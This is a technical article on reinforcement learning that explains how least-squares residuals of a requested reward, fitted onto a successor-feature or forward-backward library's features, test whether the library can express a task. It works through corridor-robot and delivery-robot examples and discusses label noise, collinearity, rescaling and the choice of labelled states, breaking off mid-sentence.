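# Reward-projection residuals as a test of whether a successor-feature policy library can express a requested task

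## What a successor-feature policy library can and cannot represent

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It usually learns one task and must be retrained for a new one. A successor-feature policy library avoids this retraining for a certain class of tasks. It stores trained behaviours, each with a compact forecast of its effects, and the agent uses these forecasts to work out almost instantly how well each behaviour would do on a new task.

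The library can score a task only if the task's reward is a weighted sum of quantities fixed before training. A regression finds the weights that best fit the reward a user requests. The residual is the part of that reward the weighted sum fails to reproduce, and a large residual is evidence that the library cannot express the request. The strength of that evidence depends on what the library contains.

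### Reward, policy and value

The standard model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A step from one state to the next is a transition. The reward, a number attached to each transition, defines the task. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from now on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards.

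An agent can use action values to improve a policy. If it takes, in every state, the action with the highest value under π, it will do at least as well as π. But these values are specific to one reward function, so they are generally wrong for a different one.

### Cumulant features and successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by assuming a particular form for the reward:

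r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)ᵀw

The cumulant features φ are a list of d numbers measured on each transition, and the task vector w gives each feature a weight. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) suggests thinking of the features as events the agent might like or dislike, such as picking up an object, going through a door or knocking into something, and of the weights as how much it likes each one. Another example is a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change. In that case φ holds the count of each good, w holds the prices, and a new set of prices defines a new task.

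Put that form into the definition of the action value and the weights come out of the sum, because they are the same at every step:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]
= E[φ₁ᵀw + γφ₂ᵀw + γ²φ₃ᵀw + …]
= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]ᵀw
= ψ^π(s, a)ᵀw

In these expectations, the agent starts in s with action a and then follows π. The vector ψ^π(s, a) holds the successor features, and its i-th entry is the expected discounted sum of feature i under the policy. Most of the effort goes into learning ψ, which requires the same trial-and-error methods as learning an ordinary action value. But ψ does not depend on w, so once it is learned, evaluating the policy on a new task takes one inner product.

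With several policies in store, the agent can combine them by generalised policy improvement (GPI). In each state it takes the action to which any stored policy assigns the highest value:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a)ᵀw

Barreto and colleagues proved that, from every state, the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, allowing for errors in the learned ψ.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. A robot stands in a corridor with a can two steps to the west and a bottle three steps to the east. It can step west, step east or stand still, and it stands still whenever all three score the same. There are two features: the first is 1 on a transition in which the robot picks up the can, the second is 1 when it picks up the bottle, and both are 0 otherwise. The library holds a policy that fetches the can and stops, and one that fetches the bottle and stops. With γ = 0.9,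 the can policy picks up its can on the second transition, which is worth 0.9, and the bottle policy its bottle on the third, worth 0.81. A first step in the wrong direction costs two transitions. The successor features at the start are therefore these:

| Stored policy | After a step west | After a step east |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the can | (0.9, 0) | (0.729, 0) |
| Fetch the bottle | (0, 0.656) | (0, 0.81) |

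Suppose a user wants only cans, so w = (1, 0). The best score is 0.9 for a step west and 0.729 for a step east, so the robot goes west. If bottles are worth twice as much as cans, w = (1, 2), the same table gives 1.31 for west and 1.62 for east, so the robot goes east without any further training. Standing still scores lower than the better step in both cases.

With w = (1, 1), west again has the higher value, 0.9 against 0.81, so the robot goes west and picks up the can. From there the can policy has value 0 and the bottle policy has value 0.656, so the robot turns round and fetches the bottle as well. Its return is 0.9 + 0.531, about 1.43, although neither stored policy would have earned more than 0.9 alone. GPI can therefore produce behaviour that no single policy in the library produces.

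Any single reward can be written as φᵀw, since that reward could be the only feature. The restriction comes from fixing φ in advance. The reward span is the set of all rewards that some w can produce from a given φ, and the library can evaluate only rewards inside it. Whoever chooses the features therefore decides, before seeing any request, which rewards the agent will be able to represent accurately, a difficulty that *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) discusses as "the curse of φ". *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa et al., 2018) makes the choice more concrete by using the rewards of known tasks as the features. The span is then all weighted sums of those rewards, and a designer can at least ask whether the tasks of interest look like such sums.

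### A finite set of policies, or one for every task vector

The corridor robot has the older kind of library, a finite set of policies that GPI combines. Borsa and colleagues replaced the set with a continuous family. They train a single network ψ(s, a, z) in which the extra input z is itself a task vector and stands for the policy that is optimal for the reward φᵀz. Given a request w, the agent acts by

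π(s) = argmaxₐ max over z in C of ψ(s, a, z)ᵀw

where C is any collection of task vectors one likes. Let C be the training tasks and the rule is GPI over a finite library. Let C contain only w and the agent uses the one policy meant for exactly this request, without any search. Most recent systems do the latter.

Forward-backward representations do not need hand-picked features. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) trains two networks together. The forward network F(s, a, z) summarises where policy π_z will go after taking action a in state s, and the backward network B(s′, a′) summarises how to reach state s′ and action a′. Their inner product approximates how much discounted time π_z will spend at (s′, a′), relative to how common that pair is in the training data. For a given task, z is the average of reward times B over that data, and the agent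 takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz. If training is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward.

In theory this removes the reward-span limit, but in practice the finite length d of the vectors brings it back. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) showed that an exact forward-backward representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. A grid world with 104 cells and four actions would need 416 dimensions, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted optimal values for some rewards are always wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Touati and Ollivier had already seen a mild form of this in a small maze, where an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. They attributed this to spatial blurring, in which a short vector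 keeps the broad shape of a reward but loses the local detail. They also point out that with B held fixed, their method has similar properties to successor features built on B, so a residual test can use B in place of φ.

A large pretrained agent with such a family of policies is usually called a behavioural foundation model. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines it as an agent that trains without rewards in one fixed environment and can then output approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards at once. Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero, which *OMG* (2026) lists among the models for humanoid robots, both use forward-backward representations. A user can prompt such a model with a motion to imitate, a target state to reach, or a sample of states and the reward for each (*CrossBFM*, 2026). Each kind of prompt becomes a task vector. Only the last starts from an explicit reward,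 so it is the natural one to use for a residual test.

Such a test matters more for these models than for the corridor robot. Their features often come from an autoencoder or a contrastive learning method, as *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes, and have no names like "can" and "bottle", so nobody can tell whether a request is in the span just by looking at it.

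Both forms of library also assume that only the reward changes. Successor features predict what a policy will do in the environment where it trained, so the predictions become inaccurate if, for example, the floor becomes slippery. In an experiment in *Robust Successor Features* (2026), agents faced varying transition probabilities but received the true reward weights, so a reward residual would have been zero throughout. Borsa and colleagues' approximator had a mean error of 0.131, compared with 0.063 for a version that also took the dynamics as an input.

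### Reward span and policy coverage

Even when the environment is unchanged, a library can fail on a requested task in two ways. The predefined features may miss something that matters, and evaluating old policies quickly does not by itself yield an optimal policy for a new reward. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies these as the main limitations of successor features.

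A reward lies outside the span if the library lacks features needed to express it, and such features are easy to omit by accident. Touati and Ollivier observe that for tasks of the form "reach this point", a library with user-supplied features needs one feature for each possible goal, and a continuous space has infinitely many. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that behavioural foundation models are guaranteed to produce an optimal policy when the reward lies in the span of their learned features, but that the rewards people request may lie outside it.

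Policy coverage is whether the library holds policies that are good for a given task vector, which is separate from whether the task is in the span of the features. In the robot-arm experiment of Barreto and colleagues, the arm had to reach one of 12 targets, and the 12 features were the negated distances to those targets, so all 12 tasks were in the span from the start. The agent trained on only four of them. Its performance on the other eight also improved because of GPI, but being in the span did not guarantee that improvement.

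*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every admissible task vector, and proves that GPI over such a set is optimal for all of those tasks. Admissible vectors have non-negative weights that sum to one, so a request that makes a feature undesirable falls outside the theorem unless the designer also includes the feature's negative. The library need not store the whole set. In Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game where a submarine collects treasure under a time penalty, the two features are the value of the treasure and a constant −1 per step. GPI over three well-chosen policies recovered the entire coverage set. A rival method, which always trains on the task where the current library does worst, stopped early with an inadequate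 set, even though both libraries had the same features and therefore the same span.

In principle, a family of policies indexed by task vector has no gaps of this kind, because every task vector corresponds to a policy. That policy can still be bad, which for a user has the same effect as a gap. Di Ventura and colleagues say that indexing policies by task vector removes the error of searching too small a set but may increase approximation error, especially where training covered the task vectors sparsely.

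Span and coverage vary independently, and the corridor robot can supply an example of each combination.

| | The library has a good policy | The library has no good policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the span | Pay 1 for the can. | Pay 1 for the bottle, when the library holds only the can policy. |
| Reward out of the span | Pay 1 for the can and charge 1 for entering a stairwell past the bottle. | Pay 1 for each step spent at a charging point past the can. |

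The residual distinguishes only the rows of this table, because it compares the requested reward with the fitted one and doesn't involve the policies. The bottle request has a residual of zero, but if the library holds only the can policy, every action at the start scores 0 and the robot never moves. The stairwell request has a nonzero residual because neither feature registers stairs, but performance doesn't suffer, since the robot fetches the can without going near the stairs. Distinguishing the columns requires examining the policies.

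### Why nothing visibly breaks

A policy library does not raise an error when it receives a task it cannot represent. Least-squares regression, the usual way to find the task vector, returns the best-fitting weights even when the fit is poor, and the library still selects the highest-scoring action in every state. Touati and Ollivier state the consequence for their own method: "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." The same happens to the charging-point request in the corridor, where both weights are zero.

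That case at least looks odd, because the robot does not move. A partial match is harder to notice. The size of the task vector could help reveal it, since a reward that barely correlates with the features produces small weights, but some procedures discard the size. The procedure that Tu and colleagues propose ends by rescaling the vector to length one. This does not affect the choice of action, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does make a weak match look like a strong one.

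The agent's own forecast does not help either, because ψᵀw predicts the return under the fitted reward. Suppose the user wants the can picked up only after the bottle has gone, and gives a reward of 1 for that and 0 for everything else. The first feature records a can pickup whether or not the bottle is still there. If half of the can pickups in the data happened after the bottle had gone, the regression sets w = (0.5, 0), and the library forecasts a return of 0.45 for going west. The robot goes to the can, picks it up with the bottle still in place, and gets a return of 0. Fetching the bottle first would have returned 0.478, and the library produces that behaviour when given the task vector (1, 2). The error is visible in the fit, which assigns 0.5 to every can pickup, while the user's reward is 1 for some and 0 for the rest.

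## Fitting the requested reward and computing the residual

The regression that chooses the task vector also produces the residual, so testing a request takes little more work than serving it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect transitions and label each one with the reward the user requests for it.
2. Compute the cumulant features φ on each transition.
3. Find the task vector w that makes the mean squared difference between φᵀw and the labels as small as possible.
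4. Subtract the fitted reward φᵀw from the labels. What remains is the residual e.
5. Report the root-mean-square residual (RMSE), the largest absolute residual, R², and a list of the transitions with the largest residuals.

Step 3 is ordinary least squares.

### A delivery robot

A robot carries parcels around an office building. Its log holds 10,000 transitions from 500 episodes, each ending with a delivery. The library's two features are "delivered", which is 1 on a transition that completes a delivery and 0 otherwise, and a constant 1. The user wants quick deliveries but doesn't want the robot to disturb people in a quiet room. The requested reward is therefore −1 for every transition, with a further +10 for a delivery and −20 for entering the quiet room. The robot entered that room once in the log.

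Because this reward is a simple rule, a script can label the entire log. Labels are not always this easy to get. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, point out that the pretraining data may be proprietary or lost, and that for a model trained on camera images, someone may have to judge success from a single picture. In benchmark experiments, a simulator provides the labels. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, used 10,000 labels for most tasks.

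To solve for w, set the derivative of the mean squared error to zero. With E[·] as the average over the labelled transitions, this gives

E[φ(r − φᵀw)] = 0

and so, if the matrix E[φφᵀ] has an inverse,

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φr]

Let w₁ be the weight on "delivered" and w₂ the weight on the constant. Deliveries make up 5% of the log, the label on a delivery is 9, and the average label is −0.502, so the robot's two equations are

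0.05w₁ + 0.05w₂ = 0.45
0.05w₁ + w₂ = −0.502

The first says that w₁ + w₂ = 9. Substituting that into the second gives w₂ = −1.002 and w₁ = 10.002. The log contains only three kinds of transition, so the whole fit goes into a small table:

| Transition | Count | Features | Requested reward | Fitted reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 9,499 | (0, 1) | −1 | −1.002 | 0.002 |
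| Delivery | 500 | (1, 1) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Entering the quiet room | 1 | (0, 1) | −21 | −1.002 | −19.998 |

An ordinary step and entering the quiet room have the same features, so they must have the same fitted reward. Least squares sets that reward to the average over the 9,500 transitions, so the penalty of 20 lowers the reward for each step by 0.002.

### Reading the residual

The summary statistics for the robot are

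RMSE = √E[e²] = 0.200
R² = 1 − E[e²]/Var(r) = 1 − 0.040/4.792 = 0.992

The RMSE is in the units of the reward, while R² is unitless and gives the share of the labels' variance that the fit accounts for. The fit looks excellent by both measures, but deliveries alone account for about 4.75 of the 4.79 units of variance. R² therefore mostly reflects how well the library represents deliveries, which was not in doubt.

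The largest absolute residual is 19.998, twice the bonus for a delivery. It occurs at one transition, which the user can find in the list of largest residuals. In the log, that transition is the robot entering the quiet room. The list is usually the most informative of the four outputs, because large residuals that share a visible cause suggest that a feature is missing and let the user identify it. How much this error matters depends on how often the robot's new policy would enter the room.

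Tu and colleagues describe a similar problem when high rewards are rare. The many low-reward states dominate the squared error, so the fit can assign too little reward to the few states the agent is supposed to reach.

The mean residual is useless as a measure of fit. The condition E[φ(r − φᵀw)] = 0 makes the residual times each feature average to zero, and because one feature is constant, positive and negative errors cancel. For the robot, 9,499 residuals of 0.002 offset the single residual of −19.998. A nonzero mean on the fitted data indicates a bug, provided the features include a constant and the fit has no penalty term.

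A more common bug is misalignment between labels and features. Some libraries compute φ from the state in which the transition ends. Others, such as the Hilbert representations that Di Ventura and colleagues describe, use the change in an embedding from one state to the next, φ(s′) − φ(s). The regression has to use the same φ as the library. Suppose an off-by-one error attaches each of the robot's labels to the transition before the correct one. The weight on delivery becomes −0.52, which penalizes deliveries, and the RMSE rises to 2.19, about eleven times the residual from the quiet room.

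### The forward-backward version

A forward-backward representation has a shorter formula for its task vector:

z = E[B(s)r(s)]

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a linear regression of the reward onto the span of B, although the inverse matrix is missing. The explanation is that the forward network has absorbed the inverse. As Touati and colleagues show, F holds the successor features of E[BBᵀ]⁻¹B, and not those of B itself. The fitted reward is therefore

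B(s)ᵀE[BBᵀ]⁻¹z

which is exactly what least squares on B would give, so the residual is the same as well.

The inverse disappears when E[BBᵀ] is the identity matrix, meaning that the features are uncorrelated with one another and each has a mean square of 1. Such features are called whitened. Any linearly independent features can be whitened by multiplying them by E[BBᵀ]^(−1/2), and Touati and Ollivier prove that this leaves the policies unchanged if F changes to match. In practice, training includes a penalty that pushes E[BBᵀ] towards the identity but doesn't get it there exactly, so it's safer to keep the inverse when computing the residual. For example, the robot's features are far from whitened. If their z of (0.45, −0.502) is used directly as the weights, a delivery earns −0.052 and the RMSE is 2.09 instead of 0.200.

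The two formulas also respond differently to a change in the data. The average in z must be taken over the data that trained F and B. Ollivier (2025) observes in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that, with the inverse included, a reward inside the span gives the same task vector whichever states the user labels, as long as those states are varied enough to determine it. A user whose labels come from other data can fit w to them by ordinary regression, then compute z = E[BBᵀ]w, with E[BBᵀ] taken over the training data.

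Ollivier notes that a forward-backward model's policies are optimal for the fitted reward only if F is perfectly trained, and recommends training them explicitly on that reward. Without this training, the residual measures how far the requested reward is from the one the agent should be pursuing, which may differ from the one it actually pursues.

### Too few labels

A regression on d features has d weights. If there are at most d labelled transitions and their feature vectors are linearly independent, some weight vector w reproduces every label exactly. The residual is then zero for any reward, including random numbers.

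The problem shrinks as labels accumulate. For labels that are pure noise, the expected R² on the fitted data is about d/n, where n is the number of labels. With 50 features and 10,000 labels, as in most of the experiments by Touati and colleagues, this is 0.005, which is negligible. With 50 features and 100 labels it is 0.5, and a user who had labelled 100 video frames by hand might conclude that the library captures half of a reward it cannot represent at all. Task vectors can also be longer than 50. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) puts their usual length in the hundreds.

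The user can correct this by computing the residual on labels that were not used in the fit. In the example with 50 features and 100 noise labels, the RMSE on the fitted data would be about 0.71 times the standard deviation of the noise. On fresh labels it would be about 1.42 times, if the features are roughly Gaussian, because the weights have fitted the noise in the first sample. A gap that wide means that the user needs more labels before using the residual to judge whether the requested reward lies in the span of the features.

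The split should keep whole episodes together, because neighbouring transitions are often nearly identical and a held-out transition is hardly a fresh test if its neighbour was in the fit. Rare events can also make the held-out error depend heavily on the split. Suppose the user fits the robot's reward on 400 episodes and holds out 100, which contain 2,000 transitions. If the visit to the quiet room is among the 400, the held-out RMSE is 0.003 and does not reveal the problem. If it is among the 100, the held-out RMSE is 0.447. In five-fold cross-validation, the user divides the episodes into five groups, holds out each in turn, and pools the residuals. Every transition is then held out once, so the visit is always counted, and the pooled RMSE is again 0.200.

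### Noisy labels

Labels can also be wrong at random, for example because someone assigned them in a hurry. On a large held-out sample, the mean squared residual is then the squared misfit plus the variance of the noise, and only the misfit depends on the span. If the robot's user had never mentioned the quiet room but had given labels with random errors of standard deviation 0.2, the RMSE would also have been 0.200. But the largest of 10,000 residuals would be around 0.8 if the errors were Gaussian, compared with 20 for the quiet room.

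To measure the noise separately, the user can have some transitions labelled twice. Half the mean squared difference between the two labels estimates the noise variance, which the user can subtract from the mean squared residual. This works only if the errors in the two labels are independent. If a person misjudges a transition the same way both times, the labels will agree and the mistake will count as part of the request.

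Noise distorts the task vector z less than the residual, because it averages out in the fit. Touati and Ollivier similarly note that when rewards are random, z depends only on their expected value.

Standard measures of uncertainty assume that noise is the only problem. Rupf and colleagues infer the task while the agent is acting, and their method keeps track of an ellipsoid of task vectors that are compatible with the rewards so far. Their guarantees assume that the reward is in the span apart from random noise. The observed rewards determine where the centre of the ellipsoid lies, but its shape depends only on the features of the visited states, so it shrinks as data come in even if the reward is far outside the span. A small ellipsoid means that the agent has pinned down the best-fitting weights. It's no evidence that those weights fit well. (The method did perform well in experiments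 where the assumption failed, so this is a limit on what the ellipsoid can diagnose more than a criticism of the method.)

### Nearly collinear features and ridge penalties

Features are collinear when one of them is a weighted sum of the others, in which case E[φφᵀ] has no inverse. If they are nearly collinear, the inverse exists, but small errors in the labels can produce large changes in the weights. Suppose the robot had a third feature, "moving", equal to 1 on all but three of the logged transitions. Thousands of labels would pin down the sum of the weights on "moving" and the constant, but the split between the two weights would depend on the other three labels. The residual over the log would look acceptable whatever those three labels were, even though the fitted reward for standing still could be badly wrong.

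The test works even if the weights aren't unique, because the residual depends only on the span of the features. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) notes that the same is true of the policies. When features are exactly collinear, many task vectors fit equally well, and the pseudo-inverse gives one of them. The pseudo-inverse is a substitute for the inverse that ignores directions in which the features never vary.

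Collinearity can make a library's span much smaller than the length of its feature vector suggests. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* reports the share of eigenvalues of E[φφᵀ] above 0.0001, which is the share of directions in which the features vary appreciably. On a maze with 100 features, this share was 0.31 for features from an autoencoder and 0.15 for those from a model that predicts the next state. Averaged over 20 goals, agents with these features scored 4 and 8, while a forward-backward agent, whose share was 1, scored 710. Touati and colleagues think the encoders learned little beyond the position (x, y), which describes the maze well enough. But a reward of the form ax + by cannot single out a goal in the middle of a room. The reward can therefore lie outside the span even when the features describe the state completely.

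Features with a small span can still perform well. On a four-legged robot, the features from the prediction model again spanned only about 7 or 8 of 50 directions (a share of 0.15), but they scored the best of the ten methods in three of the four tasks with the same training data.

Ridge regression is the other common treatment for near-collinearity. It adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors, which guarantees an inverse and keeps the weights from growing large. Rupf and colleagues use it because their agent starts with almost no data:

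w = (λI + Σφφᵀ)⁻¹Σφr

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so it creates a residual even for a reward that lies exactly in the span. With λ = 100, the robot's delivery weight falls from 10.0 to 8.25 and the RMSE rises from 0.20 to 0.43. Most of that increase comes from deliveries, which the library can represent perfectly. A user who needs the penalty should choose λ by its held-out error and check that halving λ doesn't change the residual much.

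### A missing constant

Many libraries lack the constant feature that the robot's library includes. Without it, the regression can give weight only to deliveries. It sets that weight to 9, leaves a residual of −1 on every ordinary step, and returns an RMSE of 0.997 and an R² of 0.79.

Whether a constant offset in the reward matters depends on whether the task ends. If the task never ends, a constant reward c adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every action in every state, so it doesn't change which action is best. The user can then include an intercept in the regression, leave it out of the task vector, and compute the residual from the fit with the intercept. Without the intercept, a harmless offset would cause a false alarm.

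The robot's episodes end with a delivery, so the constant does influence behaviour, because each extra step adds another −1 to the return. An intercept in the regression would make the residual small, but the library would have no matching successor feature, so it would not account for the time penalty. For episodic tasks, the residual should therefore come from a fit without an intercept, unless the library has a constant among its features and a learned prediction of the discounted number of steps remaining.

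### Rewards orthogonal to the features, and rescaling

A reward is orthogonal to the features if its product with each of them averages to zero. Such a reward gets a task vector of zero, like the charging-point request in the corridor, so the residual is the entire reward. Sikchi and colleagues mention this as the extreme case of a more general problem, in which projecting a reward onto the features removes crucial parts of the task.

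A task vector of zero would be a clear warning, but real data seldom produce one. With 50 whitened features and 10,000 labels of +1 or −1 chosen by coin flips, chance correlations give each weight a typical size of 0.01. The task vector then has a length of about 0.07, which is still small enough to look suspicious.

Rescaling the task vector, as Tu and colleagues do, removes that clue. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* describes networks that receive every task vector at length √d, which is 7.07 for 50 features. At that length, the coin-flip vector is 100 times longer than it was before rescaling and as long as the vector for a reward that fits perfectly. The agent will carry out whatever task the chance correlations describe, and nothing in its input distinguishes this from a sensible request.

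The user should therefore record the fit before rescaling w. The length of w is not enough on its own, because multiplying the reward by ten also multiplies the length by ten. With whitened features, ‖w‖² equals the mean square of the fitted reward, so dividing it by the mean square of the requested reward gives the share of the requested reward's mean square that the library captures. For the coin flips, this share is 0.005, the same d/n as before.

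Rescaling also corrupts the residual if it comes first. The robot's task vector has length 10.05. Shrinking it to length 1 and then subtracting gives an RMSE of 2.02, nearly all of it due to the change of scale. If a system exposes only the rescaled vector z, the user can recover the scale by multiplying the fitted reward by

c = E[r φᵀz] / E[(φᵀz)²]

For the robot, c is 10.05, and the RMSE returns to 0.200. Tu and colleagues' method changes the vector's direction as well as its length, so no multiplier can undo the change. The least-squares residual still tests whether the request is in the span, but the agent now pursues a different reward. To see how far that reward is from the request, the user needs a second residual, computed from the adjusted vector.

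## Choosing the states on which the residual is measured

A least-squares fit averages squared error over the transitions the user has labelled. The distribution of these transitions, called the labelling distribution ρ, therefore affects which task vector the regression returns and sets how much each remaining error counts in the RMSE.

### One request, four task vectors

In this table the delivery robot's request is always the same, and only the labelled transitions change.

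| Labelled transitions | Task vector | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| The log without its one entry into the quiet room | (10, −1) | 0 |
| The full log | (10.002, −1.002) | 0.200 |
| A designed set: 80 ordinary steps, 10 deliveries, 10 entries into the quiet room | (12.22, −3.22) | 5.96 |
| One six-step route through the quiet room | (14, −5) | 7.30 |

The route in the last row consists of four ordinary steps, the step into the quiet room, and a delivery.

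All four fits give a delivery a reward of 9, and the second weight is the reward for everything else. The quiet room and a corridor share the same features, so the penalty for an ordinary step grows as the quiet room appears more often among the labels. In the last vector, the penalty is 5 per step, but the user asked for 1. Labelling more visits to the room increases this penalty but does not help keep the robot out.

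Touati and Ollivier prove the general version for forward-backward models. If the backward network B is fixed and the forward network is fully trained, then for any bounded reward, the returned policy is optimal for the L²(ρ) projection of that reward onto the span of B. This projection is the fitted reward, meaning the reward in the span with the smallest mean squared distance from the requested reward under ρ. If the requested reward lies outside the span, changing ρ generally changes the projection, and the agent then solves a different task, possibly perfectly.

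ρ doesn't affect the task vector of a request inside the span, so the user can also test a request, with little extra work, by fitting its task vector on two varied sets of labels with different distributions and comparing the results. If the vectors differ by more than label noise can explain, the request is outside the span. The robot's request clearly fails this test, because its second weight is −1.002 when fitted on the full log and −5 when fitted on the six-step route. Agreement between the vectors is weaker evidence, because both sets may lack the same rare event.

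The residual can be measured on different transitions from those used for the fit. The fit determines what the agent will pursue, so it should usually use a broad set of transitions. The user can then hold the fitted reward fixed and compute its residual on several other sets. It's best to report these residuals separately, because pooling the sets would create another ρ with arbitrary proportions.

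### Where to take the labels

The pretraining data are the usual choice. They are plentiful, the successor features are likely to be most accurate there, and a forward-backward model already needs an average over them. But how often each state appears in the data depends on how someone explored, not on the request. Touati and Ollivier explored their mazes with random actions. For a simulated robot arm and the game Ms. Pac-Man, they mostly followed policies for random task vectors. States that such exploration seldom reaches have little influence on the fit or the RMSE, and states it never reaches have none. Touati and Ollivier remark that their theory only makes sense if ρ covers every reachable part of the state space.

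A uniform sample would remove the effect of the exploration method. In a small grid world, the user can label every cell. In a larger environment, it's unclear which set of states to sample uniformly. The simulated humanoid in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* has a state of 358 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers don't describe a position the body can take. A large residual at an impossible state is harmless, but it would still raise the RMSE.

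A designed set avoids this if the designer picks from states that can occur. D-optimal design, the standard statistical method, chooses the states whose labels give the most precise estimate of the weights. It assumes the linear model is correct, so it is a poor way to look for misfit. The delivery robot has only two distinct feature vectors, one for deliveries and one for everything else. A D-optimal design would give each of them half the labels and would not distinguish between the quiet room and a corridor. Taking the same number of labels from each room on the floor plan would work much better here.

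Rollouts of the selected policy put the labels on the states where the agent will collect its reward. The mean residual along these rollouts is also easy to interpret, because it is the average amount by which the fitted reward misstates what the agent receives per step. One drawback is that somebody has to run the policy, in a simulator or somewhere it can do no damage. A more serious problem is that the rollouts contain no information about opportunities the policy misses. With the charging-point request, the corridor robot stands still, so the requested and fitted rewards are both 0 at every step and the residual is zero, even though the library has failed completely.

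Rollouts of every library policy include the charging point if any stored policy passes it. They also don't depend on the request, so the user can collect them once and relabel them for each new task. With a continuous family of policies, the user has to sample task vectors, and random ones can be wasteful. Rupf and colleagues compared several sources of data by fitting a task vector to the first n transitions from each and running the resulting policy. Data from random library policies did worse than data from a generic exploration method that seeks out unfamiliar states. The experiment measured how well the weights can be identified from the data, which isn't quite the same as how well a misfit can be detected, but data from a policy that stays in a small region are bad for both. If the best behaviour for the request isn't in the library, these rollouts may also miss the states it would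 visit.

The last option is for the user to name the states that matter, such as the quiet room, the top of the stairs, or a person standing close to the robot. A few labels may be enough, and they can reveal an error that thousands of labels on random states would miss. A demonstration of the desired behaviour serves the same purpose for a longer sequence of states. However, users can only name states they think of. These states also don't form a natural distribution, so their largest residual is more useful than their average. Adding them to the fit as well requires recomputing everything else, because the extra weight on them changes the task vector, as it did in the table.

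### A circular choice

The most relevant states are those the selected policy will visit and those the best policy would visit. The user knows neither set at the start. The selected policy depends on the fit, which depends on the labels. Finding the best policy's states would require solving the requested task from scratch, which the library is supposed to make unnecessary.

Touati and Ollivier face a similar problem in pretraining. They prove that errors in the forward-backward model matter at state-action pairs one step away from the optimal trajectories. But those trajectories belong to tasks nobody has requested yet, so they advise keeping the error low for as many task vectors as possible.

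Repeatedly fitting, running the selected policy, and labeling the states it visits can still settle on a bad answer. For the delivery robot, refitting on the six-step route changes the penalty per step from 1.002 to 5, but the penalty is still the same for every step, so the robot still takes the shortest route and the next round changes nothing. The RMSE of 7.30 on that route does reveal the problem. The corridor robot stands still in every round with a residual of zero, so the residual gives no sign of the failure. Iteration helps when the early rounds visit a variety of states, and the user should keep the old labels instead of replacing them at each round.

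### Carrying a residual over to another distribution

For the robot, the RMSE of the same fitted reward varies widely with the states on which it is measured. A reward fitted on the full log has an RMSE of 0.200 on that log, 8.16 along the six-step route through the quiet room, and about 0.002 along a ten-step detour around the room, which consists of nine ordinary steps and a delivery.

A user who knows roughly where a policy goes can bound its residual without new labels. Let d be the policy's occupancy, the share of its time that it spends on each transition. Multiplying and dividing by ρ turns an average over d into an average over ρ:

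E_d|e| = Σ d|e| = Σ ρ(d/ρ)|e| = E_ρ[(d/ρ)|e|]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

E_d|e| ≤ √(E_ρ[(d/ρ)²]) · RMSE_ρ

The first factor measures how much the distribution of states the policy visits differs from that of the labelled states. It equals 1 when the two distributions match and grows quickly when the policy spends time in states that are rare among the labelled ones. If the policy visits a state with no labels, the inequality gives no bound.

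For the six-step route, with every step counted equally, the ratios are these:

| Transition | Share of the log (ρ) | Share of the route (d) | d/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.9499 | 4/6 | 0.70 |
| Delivery | 0.05 | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| Entering the quiet room | 0.0001 | 1/6 | 1,667 |

The average of (d/ρ)² over the log is 278.8, and its square root is 16.7. The bound is 16.7 × 0.200 = 3.34, and the true mean absolute residual on the route is 3.33. They are close because the ratio and the residual are large at the same transition.

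For the detour, the first factor is 1.03, so the bound is 0.205, about a hundred times the true mean of 0.0019. The bound is loose because almost all of the log's RMSE comes from the quiet room, which the detour avoids, and the inequality does not account for where the errors occur. A low bound is therefore reassuring, but a high one is only a reason to look more closely.

The bound also depends on how the user groups transitions. Grouping by type is valid here because all transitions of one type have the same residual. If the user had instead treated each of the six transitions as its own group, and each had appeared once in the log, the factor would be 40.8 and the bound 8.16. In a continuous environment no state recurs exactly, so the user must either group states or estimate the ratio with a model.

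### How many labels a rare state needs

None of this helps if the labels never include the state in question. If a state has frequency p in the data, the chance that n independent labels include it at least once is

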